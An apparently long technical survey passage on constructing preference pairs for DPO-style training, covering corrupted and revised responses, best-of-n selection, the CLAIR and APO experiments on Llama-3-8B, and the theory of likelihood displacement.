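Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, sampled five solutions to each problem from a model and picked a correct one. They then had the same model insert errors into individual steps by replacing, swapping or deleting terms. The edits changed only about ten tokens per step, and a limit on edit distance removed larger rewrites. The inserted errors imitated the model's usual mistakes, about 75% of which were miscalculations, wrong substitutions or dropped terms. Training on these edited steps together with ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

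Corrupting a correct solution takes little compute, since even a small model can introduce an error into a calculation. But the two solutions in each pair are then so similar that DPO can easily lower the likelihood of the correct one. The training loss therefore included an extra term that pushed this likelihood back up whenever it fell below its starting value.

A convincing mistake is harder to write outside mathematics. Jiang and colleagues compared both directions of editing, with and without the other response as a guide. All the models scored below were trained with their modified loss, which gives extra weight to the tokens that differ between the two responses, so only the data change between rows. The first two columns show average accuracies for Llama-2-7B, and the last shows the length-controlled win rate for Llama-3-8B.

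| Training pairs | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Improved rejected response, with guide | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Improved rejected response, no guide | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| Corrupted chosen response, with guide | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
| Corrupted chosen response, no guide | 63.9 | 48.6 | 17.6 |

Improving the worse response beat corrupting the better one on every task. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because language models have mostly learned to write well and are poor at imitating realistic errors. Consistent with this, the improved responses were closer in meaning to the original chosen ones (similarity of 0.88) than the corrupted responses were to the original rejected ones (0.73). Corruption with a guide still beat the original pairs on question answering and AlpacaEval 2. Some of the differences,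 especially in mathematics, are too small to mean much.

Corrupting the chosen response gives close control over style. *VaPR* (2025), which trains models that answer questions about images, creates each rejected response by making targeted edits to the chosen one. The two stayed similar in length and wording even when responses were longer than 100 tokens, where pairs from other methods diverged more.

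### Selecting from many samples

Instead of editing responses, a developer can sample more of them and choose a pair, usually the best and worst of $n$. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains a model to reframe people's explanations of events, uses a judge model to score every candidate and pairs the highest scorer with the lowest. It keeps the pair only if the scores differ by at least 0.5, and it filters out near-duplicates.

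Drawing more samples widens the gap between the best and worst scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gap averages 1.1 standard deviations for two samples, 2.3 for five and 3.1 for ten. The scoring work grows in proportion to the number of samples, because the judge has to score every response. The judge's errors also matter more, since picking the extremes favours responses that it overrated or underrated. For example, a judge biased toward long answers will tend to put the longest near the top and the shortest near the bottom.

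Developers don't need a judge's opinion when a program or a known answer can check the result. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to decide from two screenshots whether an action on a computer had the intended effect. The model answers each case five times. Responses with a correct verdict can be used as chosen, and those with a wrong verdict can be used as rejected. A case yields no pair if all its usable responses agree, so 880 cases produced only 559 pairs. Each response also explains its verdict, but nobody checks the explanation, so a chosen response can be right for the wrong reason.

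An agent carries out a task over many steps, so two complete attempts may differ at almost every step. *What Broke & Why* (2026) narrows the comparison to one step. It looks for two attempts that reached the same state of a web page and then diverged, for example when one set a priority field to "High" as the user had asked and the other set it to "Low". The shared state is the prompt, and the two actions are the responses. This gives minimal contrast without any editing, but it works only if separate attempts happen to reach the same state.

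### Labels that come from the source

Some methods choose the preferred response before generating either one. In RLCD, which Yang, Klein and colleagues proposed in 2023, one model answers the same question under two contrasting instructions, such as to be harmless and to be harmful. The answer written under the instruction that encourages the desired behavior becomes the chosen response. This requires neither a judge nor a stronger model, but the label is wrong whenever the model ignores the opposite instruction. Jiang and colleagues also object that the model writes the two answers separately, so they may differ in many irrelevant ways.

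Developers can also rank responses by the strength of the models that wrote them. In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2024) built pairs from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, three OpenAI models of increasing ability. DPO on these pairs brought a large improvement even after further supervised fine-tuning had stopped helping. Training on easier pairs before harder ones helped further. They then applied the method to Orca, a model already trained on GPT-4's outputs, and the resulting model outperformed ChatGPT.

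Ranking responses by the strength of the model that wrote them takes little work when the responses already exist. It also works with weak models, including two small ones. The labels are right on average, but a stronger model sometimes gives the worse answer, and each model's style can reveal which response is labeled as better.

### The methods compared

The table compares the methods on each of the three meanings of "contrastive". D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured overlap and likelihood for CLAIR and its three comparison datasets. Most other entries are inferences from how each method produces its text.

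| Method | Minimal contrast | Quality gap | Likelihood before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | Fairly strong | Depends on the reviser; no check | Rejected high, chosen low |
| Two own samples and a judge | Almost as strong on the surface, but undirected | Usually small | Both high |
| Other models' responses and a judge | Weak | Varies | Both low |
| Stronger model's fresh answer | Weak | Usually large | Rejected high, chosen low |
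| Self-refinement by tree search | Strong | From failing an instruction to following it | Probably both fairly high |
| Revision against principles | Strong for small fixes, weak for refusals | Large on the principle in question | Depends on who revises |
| Human-edited responses | Strong against the edited draft, weak against the rejected response | Large against the rejected response | Edited response probably lower than its draft |
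| Contrasting instructions | Weak | Depends on whether the model complies | Depends on how unusual the instructions make the answers |
| Corrupted responses | Very strong | One error, which may be decisive | Chosen high if the model wrote it, rejected lower |
| Best and worst of $n$ own samples | Similar to two own samples | Grows with $n$ | Both high |
| Ranking by model strength | Weak | Grows with the difference in strength | Both low, unless the trained model wrote one |

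## The Llama-3 experiment with revised pairs

CLAIR pairs are awkward for DPO because the rejected response is likely and the chosen one unlikely, and the DPO loss doesn't specify whether either should become more likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore designed new losses along with the new data. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CLAIR pairs and on the three comparison datasets, using five objectives on each, and published the results in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced both Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and GPT-4 Turbo, which did the revising and judging.

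### Losses that set a direction for each response

Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) is a family of losses that specify whether the likelihood of each response should rise or fall. The experiment used two of them. With $r_w$ for the implicit reward of the chosen response and $r_l$ for that of the rejected one, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

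The APO-zero loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, and when the rejected response becomes less likely. The APO-down loss has two terms: $\sigma(r_w)$, which falls as the chosen response becomes less likely, and $-\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, which falls as the margin between the two responses grows. Both terms can fall together only if the rejected response loses more likelihood than the chosen one.

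With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss is the same for all three hypothetical training runs described earlier. The two APO losses differ between the runs. Both APO losses are 0 before training, and lower is better.

| Change for chosen | Change for rejected | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −4 | 0.37 | −0.20 | −0.09 |
| +10 | +2 | 0.37 | −0.18 | 0.04 |
| −2 | −10 | 0.37 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

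The APO-zero loss is lowest when the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, but only by a small margin. The APO-down loss is clearly lowest when both become less likely, and it is higher than before training when both become more likely.

The gradients show the intended directions more clearly. Write $\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ for the slope of the logistic function. For one pair, a training step with APO-zero moves the parameters along

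$$\beta\big[\sigma'(r_w)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \sigma'(r_l)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The slope is always positive, so every step contains a push up on the chosen response and a push down on the rejected one. Both weights are 0.25 at the start, which gives the step the same direction as a DPO step. After that, the weight on each response depends only on how far that response has moved. With APO-down, the step is

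$$-\beta\big[\big(\sigma'(r_w) - \sigma'(r_w - r_l)\big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \sigma'(r_w - r_l)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Here the weight on the chosen response is zero at the start, so training begins by pushing only the rejected response down. As the margin grows, $\sigma'(r_w - r_l)$ shrinks and training also pushes the chosen response down. If training could move the two rewards independently, the chosen reward would always fall less than half as far as the rejected one. In a real network, both pushes act on the same parameters, so neither APO loss can guarantee that the rewards move in the intended direction.

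The slope peaks at 0.25 and drops to 0.018 once a reward reaches 4 or −4. The APO-zero loss is therefore bounded, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out, and its gradient fades as either reward moves away from zero. DPO gives nearly full weight to a pair that the model ranks very wrongly, whereas APO-zero gives it almost none. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues cite a theory from the inventors of KTO that this makes training more robust, presumably because mislabelled pairs do less damage. However, APO-zero also does little to correct the model on hard pairs with correct labels.

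The choice between the losses depends on whether the chosen responses are better than what the model already writes. If they are, APO-zero fits, because the model should learn to produce them. If the model's own answers are better on average, APO-down fits, because the model can still learn from the pair which qualities to prefer, but neither response is worth imitating.

The experiment also included a paired form of KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization). The original KTO takes single responses with a label of desirable or undesirable, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues adapted it to pairs:

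$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO-pair}} = -\sigma(r_w - \beta\,\text{KL}) - \sigma(\beta\,\text{KL} - r_l)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model and is never negative. The KTO-pair loss pushes the chosen reward above $\beta\,\text{KL}$, and so above zero, and the rejected reward below $\beta\,\text{KL}$, where it may still be positive. Because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, setting KL to zero turns KTO-pair into APO-zero minus a constant, so the two losses differ only in whether they compare rewards with $\beta\,\text{KL}$ or with zero.

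This may explain an earlier finding in the KTO paper that DPO benefits from first doing SFT on the chosen responses, while KTO does well without it. KTO already raises the probability of the chosen responses, which DPO may not do.

### How the runs were set up

The researchers trained the model with five objectives (DPO, KTO-pair, the two APO losses, and SFT on the chosen responses alone) on each of four datasets, for a total of 20 runs. Each run made 18 passes through its dataset and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after every pass. All runs used $\beta = 0.1$ and cut prompts and responses to 512 tokens each. The learning rate started at $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and fell steadily to zero.

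The researchers then tested every checkpoint on two editions of MixEval-Hard, from June and August 2024, which contain different questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded each answer against the known one. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41.45% on the June edition, 17 points below GPT-4 Turbo, and 40.5% on the August edition. Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 was too expensive to run on every checkpoint, so the researchers used it only on the two checkpoints from each training run with the best MixEval-Hard scores and averaged the results.

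### The June results

The table shows the percentage-point gain on the June edition, first for the best of the 18 checkpoints and then for the average over all 18.

| Objective | CLAIR | On-policy judge | Off-policy judge | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.55 / −1.68 | 4.00 / 0.56 | 1.10 / −0.74 | −5.00 / −6.94 |
| KTO-pair | 2.15 / 0.79 | 2.45 / −0.51 | −1.00 / −2.89 | −1.20 / −5.21 |
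| SFT | 0.95 / −1.63 | 0.65 / −0.91 | −1.95 / −1.63 | 2.45 / 0.49 |
| APO-zero | 7.65 / 2.93 | 4.65 / 0.02 | 0.80 / −1.99 | −1.70 / −2.72 |
| APO-down | −1.05 / −5.22 | 3.65 / 1.60 | 2.70 / 0.64 | −6.50 / −12.51 |

Training on CLAIR pairs with APO-zero raised the model's score by 7.65 points to 49.10%, closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. This is the largest gain in the table by 3 points, and the average of 2.93 is also the highest. Training on the Stronger Preferred dataset, which uses fresh answers from GPT-4 Turbo, made the model worse under every preference loss. With DPO, even the best checkpoint lost 5.00 points.

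Swapping CLAIR pairs into an existing DPO pipeline would have produced almost none of this benefit. With DPO, CLAIR pairs gained 0.55 points at best and lost 1.68 on average, while on-policy pairs, in which a judge chose between two of Llama's own answers, gained 4.00 at best. Results with the judged on-policy pairs also depend much less on the objective. Their best gain, averaged over the five objectives, is 3.1 points, compared with 2.1 for CLAIR pairs.

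D'Oosterlinck writes in an article for Contextual AI that combining CLAIR and APO brings roughly twice the improvement of conventional methods. That fits the June edition, where the combination gained 7.65 points, about 1.9 times the 4.00 points from DPO on judged on-policy pairs. But the ratio is 1.1 on the August edition and 1.0 on AlpacaEval.

The June SFT scores contain some mistakes. The September 2024 preprint by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues gave identical SFT figures for CLAIR and the on-policy judge dataset, including the standard deviation. The journal version keeps 0.65 and −0.91 for the on-policy judge dataset and corrects the CLAIR figures to 0.95 and −1.63. It still has an impossible entry for the off-policy judge dataset, where the best checkpoint's gain is lower than the average gain. These mistakes don't affect the comparison between preference losses, but small differences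 in the SFT row are not very reliable.

### Matching the loss to the data

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the rewards on 100 held-out pairs from each dataset during training. APO-zero produced the highest rewards for both responses and APO-down the lowest. DPO began with high rewards, like APO-zero, but behaved like APO-down for most of training. Hugging Face's documentation for its widely used *DPO Trainer* similarly notes that in practice DPO widens the margin mostly by suppressing rejected responses, not by raising chosen ones.

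This gives a plausible reason for DPO's poor result on CLAIR pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's revisions are probably much better than Llama's drafts, so a loss that lets the revisions' likelihood fall discards what the model could learn from them. The ranking of the preference losses on CLAIR fits this explanation: APO-zero does best, followed by KTO-pair, DPO and APO-down. But raising the likelihood of the chosen responses isn't enough by itself. SFT does only that, and it gained at most 0.95 points. The SFT model's responses also grew by 6,108 characters on average, which suggests that it often failed to stop.

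APO-down did best on the off-policy judge dataset, where most chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama. The rule for choosing a loss implies this outcome, and the results on these two datasets are the clearest support for it.

The other two datasets fit the rule less well. In the on-policy judge dataset, the chosen response is the better of two answers from the same model, so it should be slightly better than Llama's average answer, which should favour APO-zero. APO-zero had the best single checkpoint, at 4.65 points against 3.65 for APO-down, but APO-down was ahead on the average over checkpoints, by 1.60 to 0.02, as well as on the August average and AlpacaEval. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say the losses differ less on this dataset because the chosen responses are only a little better than the model's usual ones. For Stronger Preferred, the rule also favours APO-zero, since GPT-4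 Turbo wrote the chosen responses. APO-zero lowered performance less than DPO or APO-down did, but only SFT improved it.

In a real dataset, the chosen response is usually better than the model's own answer in some pairs but not in others. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose, but didn't test, scoring each pair with a reward model before training and using the scores to choose the APO loss for each pair. The right loss for a pair may also change during training, because the model's answers can become better than a chosen response that was better at the start.

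### The August edition and AlpacaEval

The gains on the August edition of MixEval-Hard are much closer together.

| Objective | CLAIR | On-policy judge | Off-policy judge | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.05 / 2.77 | 5.20 / 2.71 | 4.30 / 2.85 | −3.10 / −4.40 |
| KTO-pair | 4.65 / 2.92 | 5.05 / 1.13 | 4.05 / 1.18 | 2.25 / 0.50 |
| SFT | 2.70 / 0.92 | 4.20 / 2.55 | 2.85 / 0.42 | 5.05 / 2.73 |
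| APO-zero | 5.95 / 4.39 | 5.35 / 2.19 | 4.65 / 1.26 | −4.85 / −12.02 |
| APO-down | −1.20 / −3.61 | 4.25 / 3.06 | 4.80 / 3.52 | 1.65 / 0.16 |

CLAIR with APO-zero still has the highest average and the highest single-checkpoint score, but its best checkpoint is now only 0.6 points ahead of the best one trained on judged on-policy pairs. Its average is 0.9 points ahead of APO-down on the off-policy judge dataset, which required no new text. DPO on CLAIR pairs gained almost nothing in June but 5.05 points in August, with the same checkpoints and different questions. So DPO's weakness on revised pairs and APO-zero's strength on them both depend partly on which thousand questions are used for evaluation.

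The APO-zero and APO-down rows for Stronger Preferred are probably swapped in the August results. On the June edition, APO-down fell by 12.51 points on average and APO-zero by 2.72. On the August edition, APO-zero appears to have collapsed and APO-down to have gained slightly. The same checkpoints are unlikely to behave so differently on two sets of similar questions. On AlpacaEval, the APO-down model's responses were 10,001 characters longer than before training, compared with 243 for APO-zero, which also suggests that APO-down was the run that went wrong.

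On AlpacaEval, judged on-policy pairs produced the largest gain, 7.63 points with APO-down. The best CLAIR run gained 5.08 points, again with APO-zero. When both datasets used APO-zero, the gains were close, at 5.51 points for judged on-policy pairs and 5.08 for CLAIR. DPO was not the best objective for any dataset on MixEval-Hard, but on AlpacaEval it was narrowly the best for the off-policy judge dataset, with a gain of 2.94 points compared with 2.40 for APO-down.

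D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give more weight to MixEval-Hard because its questions have known answers and they could run it on every checkpoint. That is reasonable if the aim is correctness, but their reviser also had to make answers clearer and more engaging, which MixEval-Hard hardly measures. The AlpacaEval figures also come from checkpoints that had done well on MixEval-Hard, so selecting checkpoints for chat quality might have produced a different ranking.

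### How much of the lead is noise

The 7.65-point gain is inflated because the researchers picked the best of 18 checkpoints on the same questions they used to report its score. The 18 checkpoints gained an average of 2.93 points, with a standard deviation of 1.98. If these gains were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest would average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, or 6.5 points. Successive checkpoints of one run are not independent, so this estimate is rough, but selection could account for most of the difference between 2.93 and 7.65. For judged on-policy pairs with APO-zero, the same calculation gives 3.0 points, compared with the best checkpoint's actual gain of 4.65.

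The August edition is only a partial check, because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report the checkpoint from each run that scored best on that edition. Choosing the checkpoint on the June questions and then reporting its August score would have been a fairer test.

The standard deviations describe variation within a run. They don't show how much the result would change with another random seed, and the researchers report only one run for each combination. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives some idea of how much scores usually vary between seeds. It trained another model, Mistral-7B, with two preference losses and repeated both over three additional seeds. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores were 34.51 ± 0.72 and 31.44 ± 1.37. A difference of half a point, such as the one between CLAIR and judged on-policy pairs with APO-zero on AlpacaEval, is smaller than both of those margins.

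Another comparison in the CLAIR experiment suggests that the variation on MixEval-Hard may be larger. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also split each pair into two training examples and trained on them with an unpaired version of APO-zero. The APO-zero loss adds a separate term for each response, so the paired and unpaired versions have the same total over the whole dataset, apart from a constant. The main difference is that in the unpaired version, the two responses to a prompt usually end up in different batches, the small groups of examples that are processed together during training.

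Splitting the pairs made little difference to the best June score on judged on-policy pairs, which went from 4.65 to 4.35 points. On CLAIR pairs, the best score fell from 7.65 to 1.40 and the average from 2.93 to −1.49. Having both responses in one batch could matter more for revised pairs, because the opposite updates on the copied text then cancel immediately. But Llama's own paired answers are almost as similar on the surface, and splitting them caused no comparable drop. Two runs with nearly the same objective may also end up several points apart by chance, in which case the 3-point lead of CLAIR over judged on-policy pairs would be weak evidence. A few repeat runs would distinguish these explanations.

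The same doubt applies to KTO-pair and APO-zero, which differ only in the position of the anchor, but their best results on CLAIR pairs were 5.5 points apart. The original, unpaired KTO fell between them on June, with a best gain of 3.75, and nearly matched APO-zero on August (5.80 versus 5.95). It took 40% to 54% longer to train than unpaired APO-zero because it must estimate the KL divergence.

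### Where the extra points came from

MixEval-Hard draws its questions from 16 older benchmarks, and three of them, TriviaQA, MMLU and DROP, supply two thirds of the June edition. TriviaQA has trivia questions, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, and DROP has questions about a passage that often require some arithmetic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the original model and for the best checkpoint trained with APO-zero on each of two datasets.

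| Source | Questions | Original model | CLAIR | On-policy judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 267 | 34.3 | 49.2 | 42.4 |
| MMLU | 231 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 42.0 |
| DROP | 167 | 50.2 | 58.7 | 64.3 |
| The other 13 | 323 | 41.2 | 50.7 | 42.3 |
| All | 988 | 41.45 | 49.10 | 46.10 |

More than half of CLAIR's improvement over the original model comes from TriviaQA. The 29,000 revised answers to general prompts are unlikely to have taught the model enough trivia facts to explain this, so training probably changed how it answers. For instance, it may have learned to commit to an answer or to add detail that helps the grader find a match. The best checkpoints from all four datasets improved on TriviaQA and got worse on MMLU, so this pattern isn't specific to revisions.

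CLAIR's lead over judged on-policy pairs amounts to about 30 questions. It was behind on MMLU and DROP and ahead on TriviaQA, but its largest advantage was on the 13 small sources combined, with about 27 more correct answers. It was ahead on 8 of those sources and behind on none. A lead across several sources is better evidence of a real difference than a lead on one, although all these figures depend on the same selection of the best checkpoint.

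### What the comparison with fresh answers isolates

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the contrast produced by revision is "a major driver of performance". Their main evidence is the difference between CLAIR and Stronger Preferred. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both, but it edited Llama's answers for CLAIR and started from scratch for Stronger Preferred. With APO-zero, the best June result was a gain of 7.65 points for CLAIR and a loss of 1.70 points for Stronger Preferred, a difference far too large to attribute to the choice of checkpoint.

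This rules out the simple explanation that CLAIR works because a stronger model writes the chosen responses. SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers raised the June score by up to 2.45 points, more than SFT on any other dataset, so those answers were worth learning from. They did harm only when training contrasted them with Llama's answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the harm to irrelevant differences between the two sets of answers.

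They also argue against the idea that likelihood explains the result, because the rewards and likelihoods followed very similar paths on both datasets while the scores went in opposite directions. But those paths are averages over whole responses, which could hide a difference between the datasets. A revision keeps much of Llama's wording and changes it in places, whereas a fresh answer can be unfamiliar throughout.

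Revised and fresh answers may also differ in quality, length and style, which the researchers didn't hold constant. The comparison therefore supports revising answers over writing fresh ones, but it doesn't show that having fewer differences caused the improvement. To test that, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest making several versions of the CLAIR dataset with increasingly heavy revisions. If minimal contrast is the cause, gains should shrink once the edits go beyond what improves the answer. They don't determine how much revision works best.

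Judged on-policy pairs are nearly as alike as CLAIR's, but they contain nothing that Llama couldn't write itself. CLAIR's lead over them could come from the knowledge that GPT-4 Turbo adds, from edits that target real faults, or from both. Repeating the Llama-3 experiment with Llama as its own reviser would separate these possibilities by showing how much of the gain remains without a stronger model. *PopAlign* (2024) includes such pairs among several types of contrast. The model answers, is then prompted to improve its answer, and the improved version becomes the chosen response. Testing weaker or merely different revisers would also be informative, because all of CLAIR's results so far depend on how GPT-4 Turbo edits.

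The results also rest on one trained model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a 2025 guide to the company's training methods, advises against testing post-training choices on a substitute model because the results depend too much on the model. By that standard, a gain for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a reason to try revised pairs on another model, but it does not predict the result. Stronger models in particular produce responses that leave a reviser less to correct.

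### Replications and later uses

No independent group appears to have repeated the benchmark comparison, although Contextual AI released the data and models. Argilla's implementation has a section headed "Replication", but it covers only how to generate the revisions, not training or scoring a model.

The APO losses have been adopted more widely than the revised pairs. TRL, the open-source library that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used for training, now offers both as settings of its DPO trainer. Its documentation gives the same rule for choosing between them: APO-zero if the model's outputs are worse than the chosen responses, and APO-down if they are better. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) discusses both losses in work on small models, and *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* includes APO-zero among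 its objectives for training speech models.

The most prominent model trained with APO is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face released in 2025 with its training details. Its developers used APO after supervised fine-tuning, and Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking training runs, described APO as a more stable alternative to DPO. According to BestHub's *Smol Training Playbook*, a summary of Hugging Face's guide, the chosen responses came from the large model Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and the loss was APO-zero, which suits chosen responses far better than the model's own. Unlike CLAIR's pairs, these have a wide quality gap and little minimal contrast. SmolLM3 shows that developers find APO-zero useful in practice, but it is not evidence that revising answers helps.

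Other recent recipes use neither method. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes open models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained with ordinary DPO. For each prompt, the developers took the highest-scoring response from a pool of models as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. This gave 245,898 pairs, more than eight times as many as in the CLAIR dataset. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, list APO with SimPO, ORPO, IPO and others in an "algorithm zoo" of DPO variants from 2023 and 2024.

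## When the two responses are too alike

Plain DPO gained almost nothing from revised pairs on the June edition of MixEval-Hard. One possible reason is that a revision is too similar to its draft. Training has to make one response more likely and the other less likely by changing the same parameters. If the responses share most of their text, a change that makes one less likely will often do the same to the other. Minimal contrast could then cause likelihood displacement, a fall in the chosen response's likelihood, which the DPO loss permits.

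### How one response drags down the other

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when this happens. Write $g_w$ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-likelihood and $g_l$ for the gradient of the rejected response's. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, each log-likelihood changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the step:

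$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The positive number $C$ is the step size times $\beta$ times the DPO weight. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ is the product of the two gradients' norms and the cosine of the angle between them. It is large when the same parameter changes would raise the probability of both responses. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

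Suppose $g_w$ has norm 1, $g_l$ has norm 2, and the cosine is 0.9, so the inner product is 1.8. In units of $C$, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and that of the rejected response by 1.8 − 4 = −2.2. Both responses become less likely, but the chosen one gains 1.4 relative to the rejected one, so the loss falls. The changes for other cosines, with the same norms, are as follows.

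| Cosine | Chosen | Rejected | Growth of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0 | +1.0 | −4.0 | 5.0 |
| −0.2 | +1.4 | −4.4 | 5.8 |

The probability of the chosen response rises if the cosine is below $\|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$, and that of the rejected response falls if the cosine is below $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$. One of these ratios is always at least 1, so at most one of the probabilities can move the wrong way. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response's gradient is often longer, which would explain why DPO tends to lower both probabilities instead of raising both. DPO lowered both when they trained Mistral 7B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts.

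### One changed word

According to Yuan and colleagues, *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) had already found that DPO lowered the likelihood of chosen responses in datasets where only a small edit distance separated the two responses. Yuan and colleagues then traced the effect token by token for responses that differ in a single token. They kept the assumption in *Smaug* that the model predicts the rest of the response more confidently after the right token than after the wrong one.

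Suppose the preferred response is "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos" and the rejected response is the same sentence with "three". DPO raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. These two pushes cancel for the words before the number, and "two" becomes more likely. After "two moons", the model already gives "Phobos" a high probability, so the upward push is weak. The probability is lower after "three moons", so the downward push is stronger. Because the two contexts are so alike, both pushes affect nearly the same prediction, and the words after "two" become less likely.

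Suppose "two" and "three" are initially equally likely, and the model gives each later token a probability of 0.9 in the correct sentence and 0.7 in the wrong one, with the remaining probability on a single alternative. By the formulas, "two" then gains 1 unit of log-likelihood and each later token loses 0.04. The chosen response as a whole therefore becomes less likely if more than 25 shared tokens follow the number. This calculation treats the contexts in the two sentences as identical, which probably overstates the loss on later tokens.

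Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the chosen answer became less likely, and its probability fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". With longer answers, the gradients of some shared words had cosines close to 1 between the two answers, while the gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions.

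However, the measured gradients in these tests still satisfied the condition for the chosen answer's likelihood to rise. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation is too loose. The theory correctly predicted the ordering of the datasets but not the point at which the likelihood starts to fall.

### Where the probability goes

A fall in the chosen response's likelihood is harmful only if the probability moves to worse responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement benign when the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

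In their simplest experiment, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model would make a given statement, and a single pair of one-word answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but that probability moved to variants such as "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

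These figures are the largest drops between any two points in training, and some of the damage was brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25, lower-case "no" had replaced it, with a gain of 0.90.

This happens because of how a model scores tokens. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, called its unembedding, and the inner product of the two lists gives that token's score. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their unembeddings, which leaves out much of what the two words have in common.

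Suppose unembeddings record only how negative and how absolute a word is, with "No" at (2, 0), "Never" at (3, 1) and "Yes" at (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −1). A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −4, the score of "No" by −2 and the score of "Yes" by +2. "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also changes the unembeddings, which favours "No", so the result depends on which effect is larger.

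Yuan and colleagues prove that a chosen response of one token becomes more likely, but their proof keeps the hidden embeddings fixed. Razin and colleagues prove much the same under that condition. In ordinary training the hidden embeddings also change, and then even a one-token response can become less likely.

Displacement can have causes other than similarity. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO raises a response's likelihood when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied by the current model. A mediocre response that wins one pair but would lose most others can therefore become less likely, even if it is very different from the response it beat.

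### The CHES score

To predict which longer pairs will cause displacement, Razin and colleagues condensed their theory into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \|S_w\|^2, \qquad S_w = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}, \quad S_l = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k}}$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen response, and $S_w$ is the sum of these embeddings over the whole response. The score has the same form as the formula for the chosen response's change, but with the sign reversed and with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall. If $S_w$ has norm 1, $S_l$ has norm 2 and the cosine is 0.9, the score is 0.8.

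Computing the score takes one forward pass per response and no training. The full theory gives each pair of positions a coefficient between −2 and 2, and the score replaces them all with 1. This is a rough simplification, since only about 69% of the coefficients were positive.

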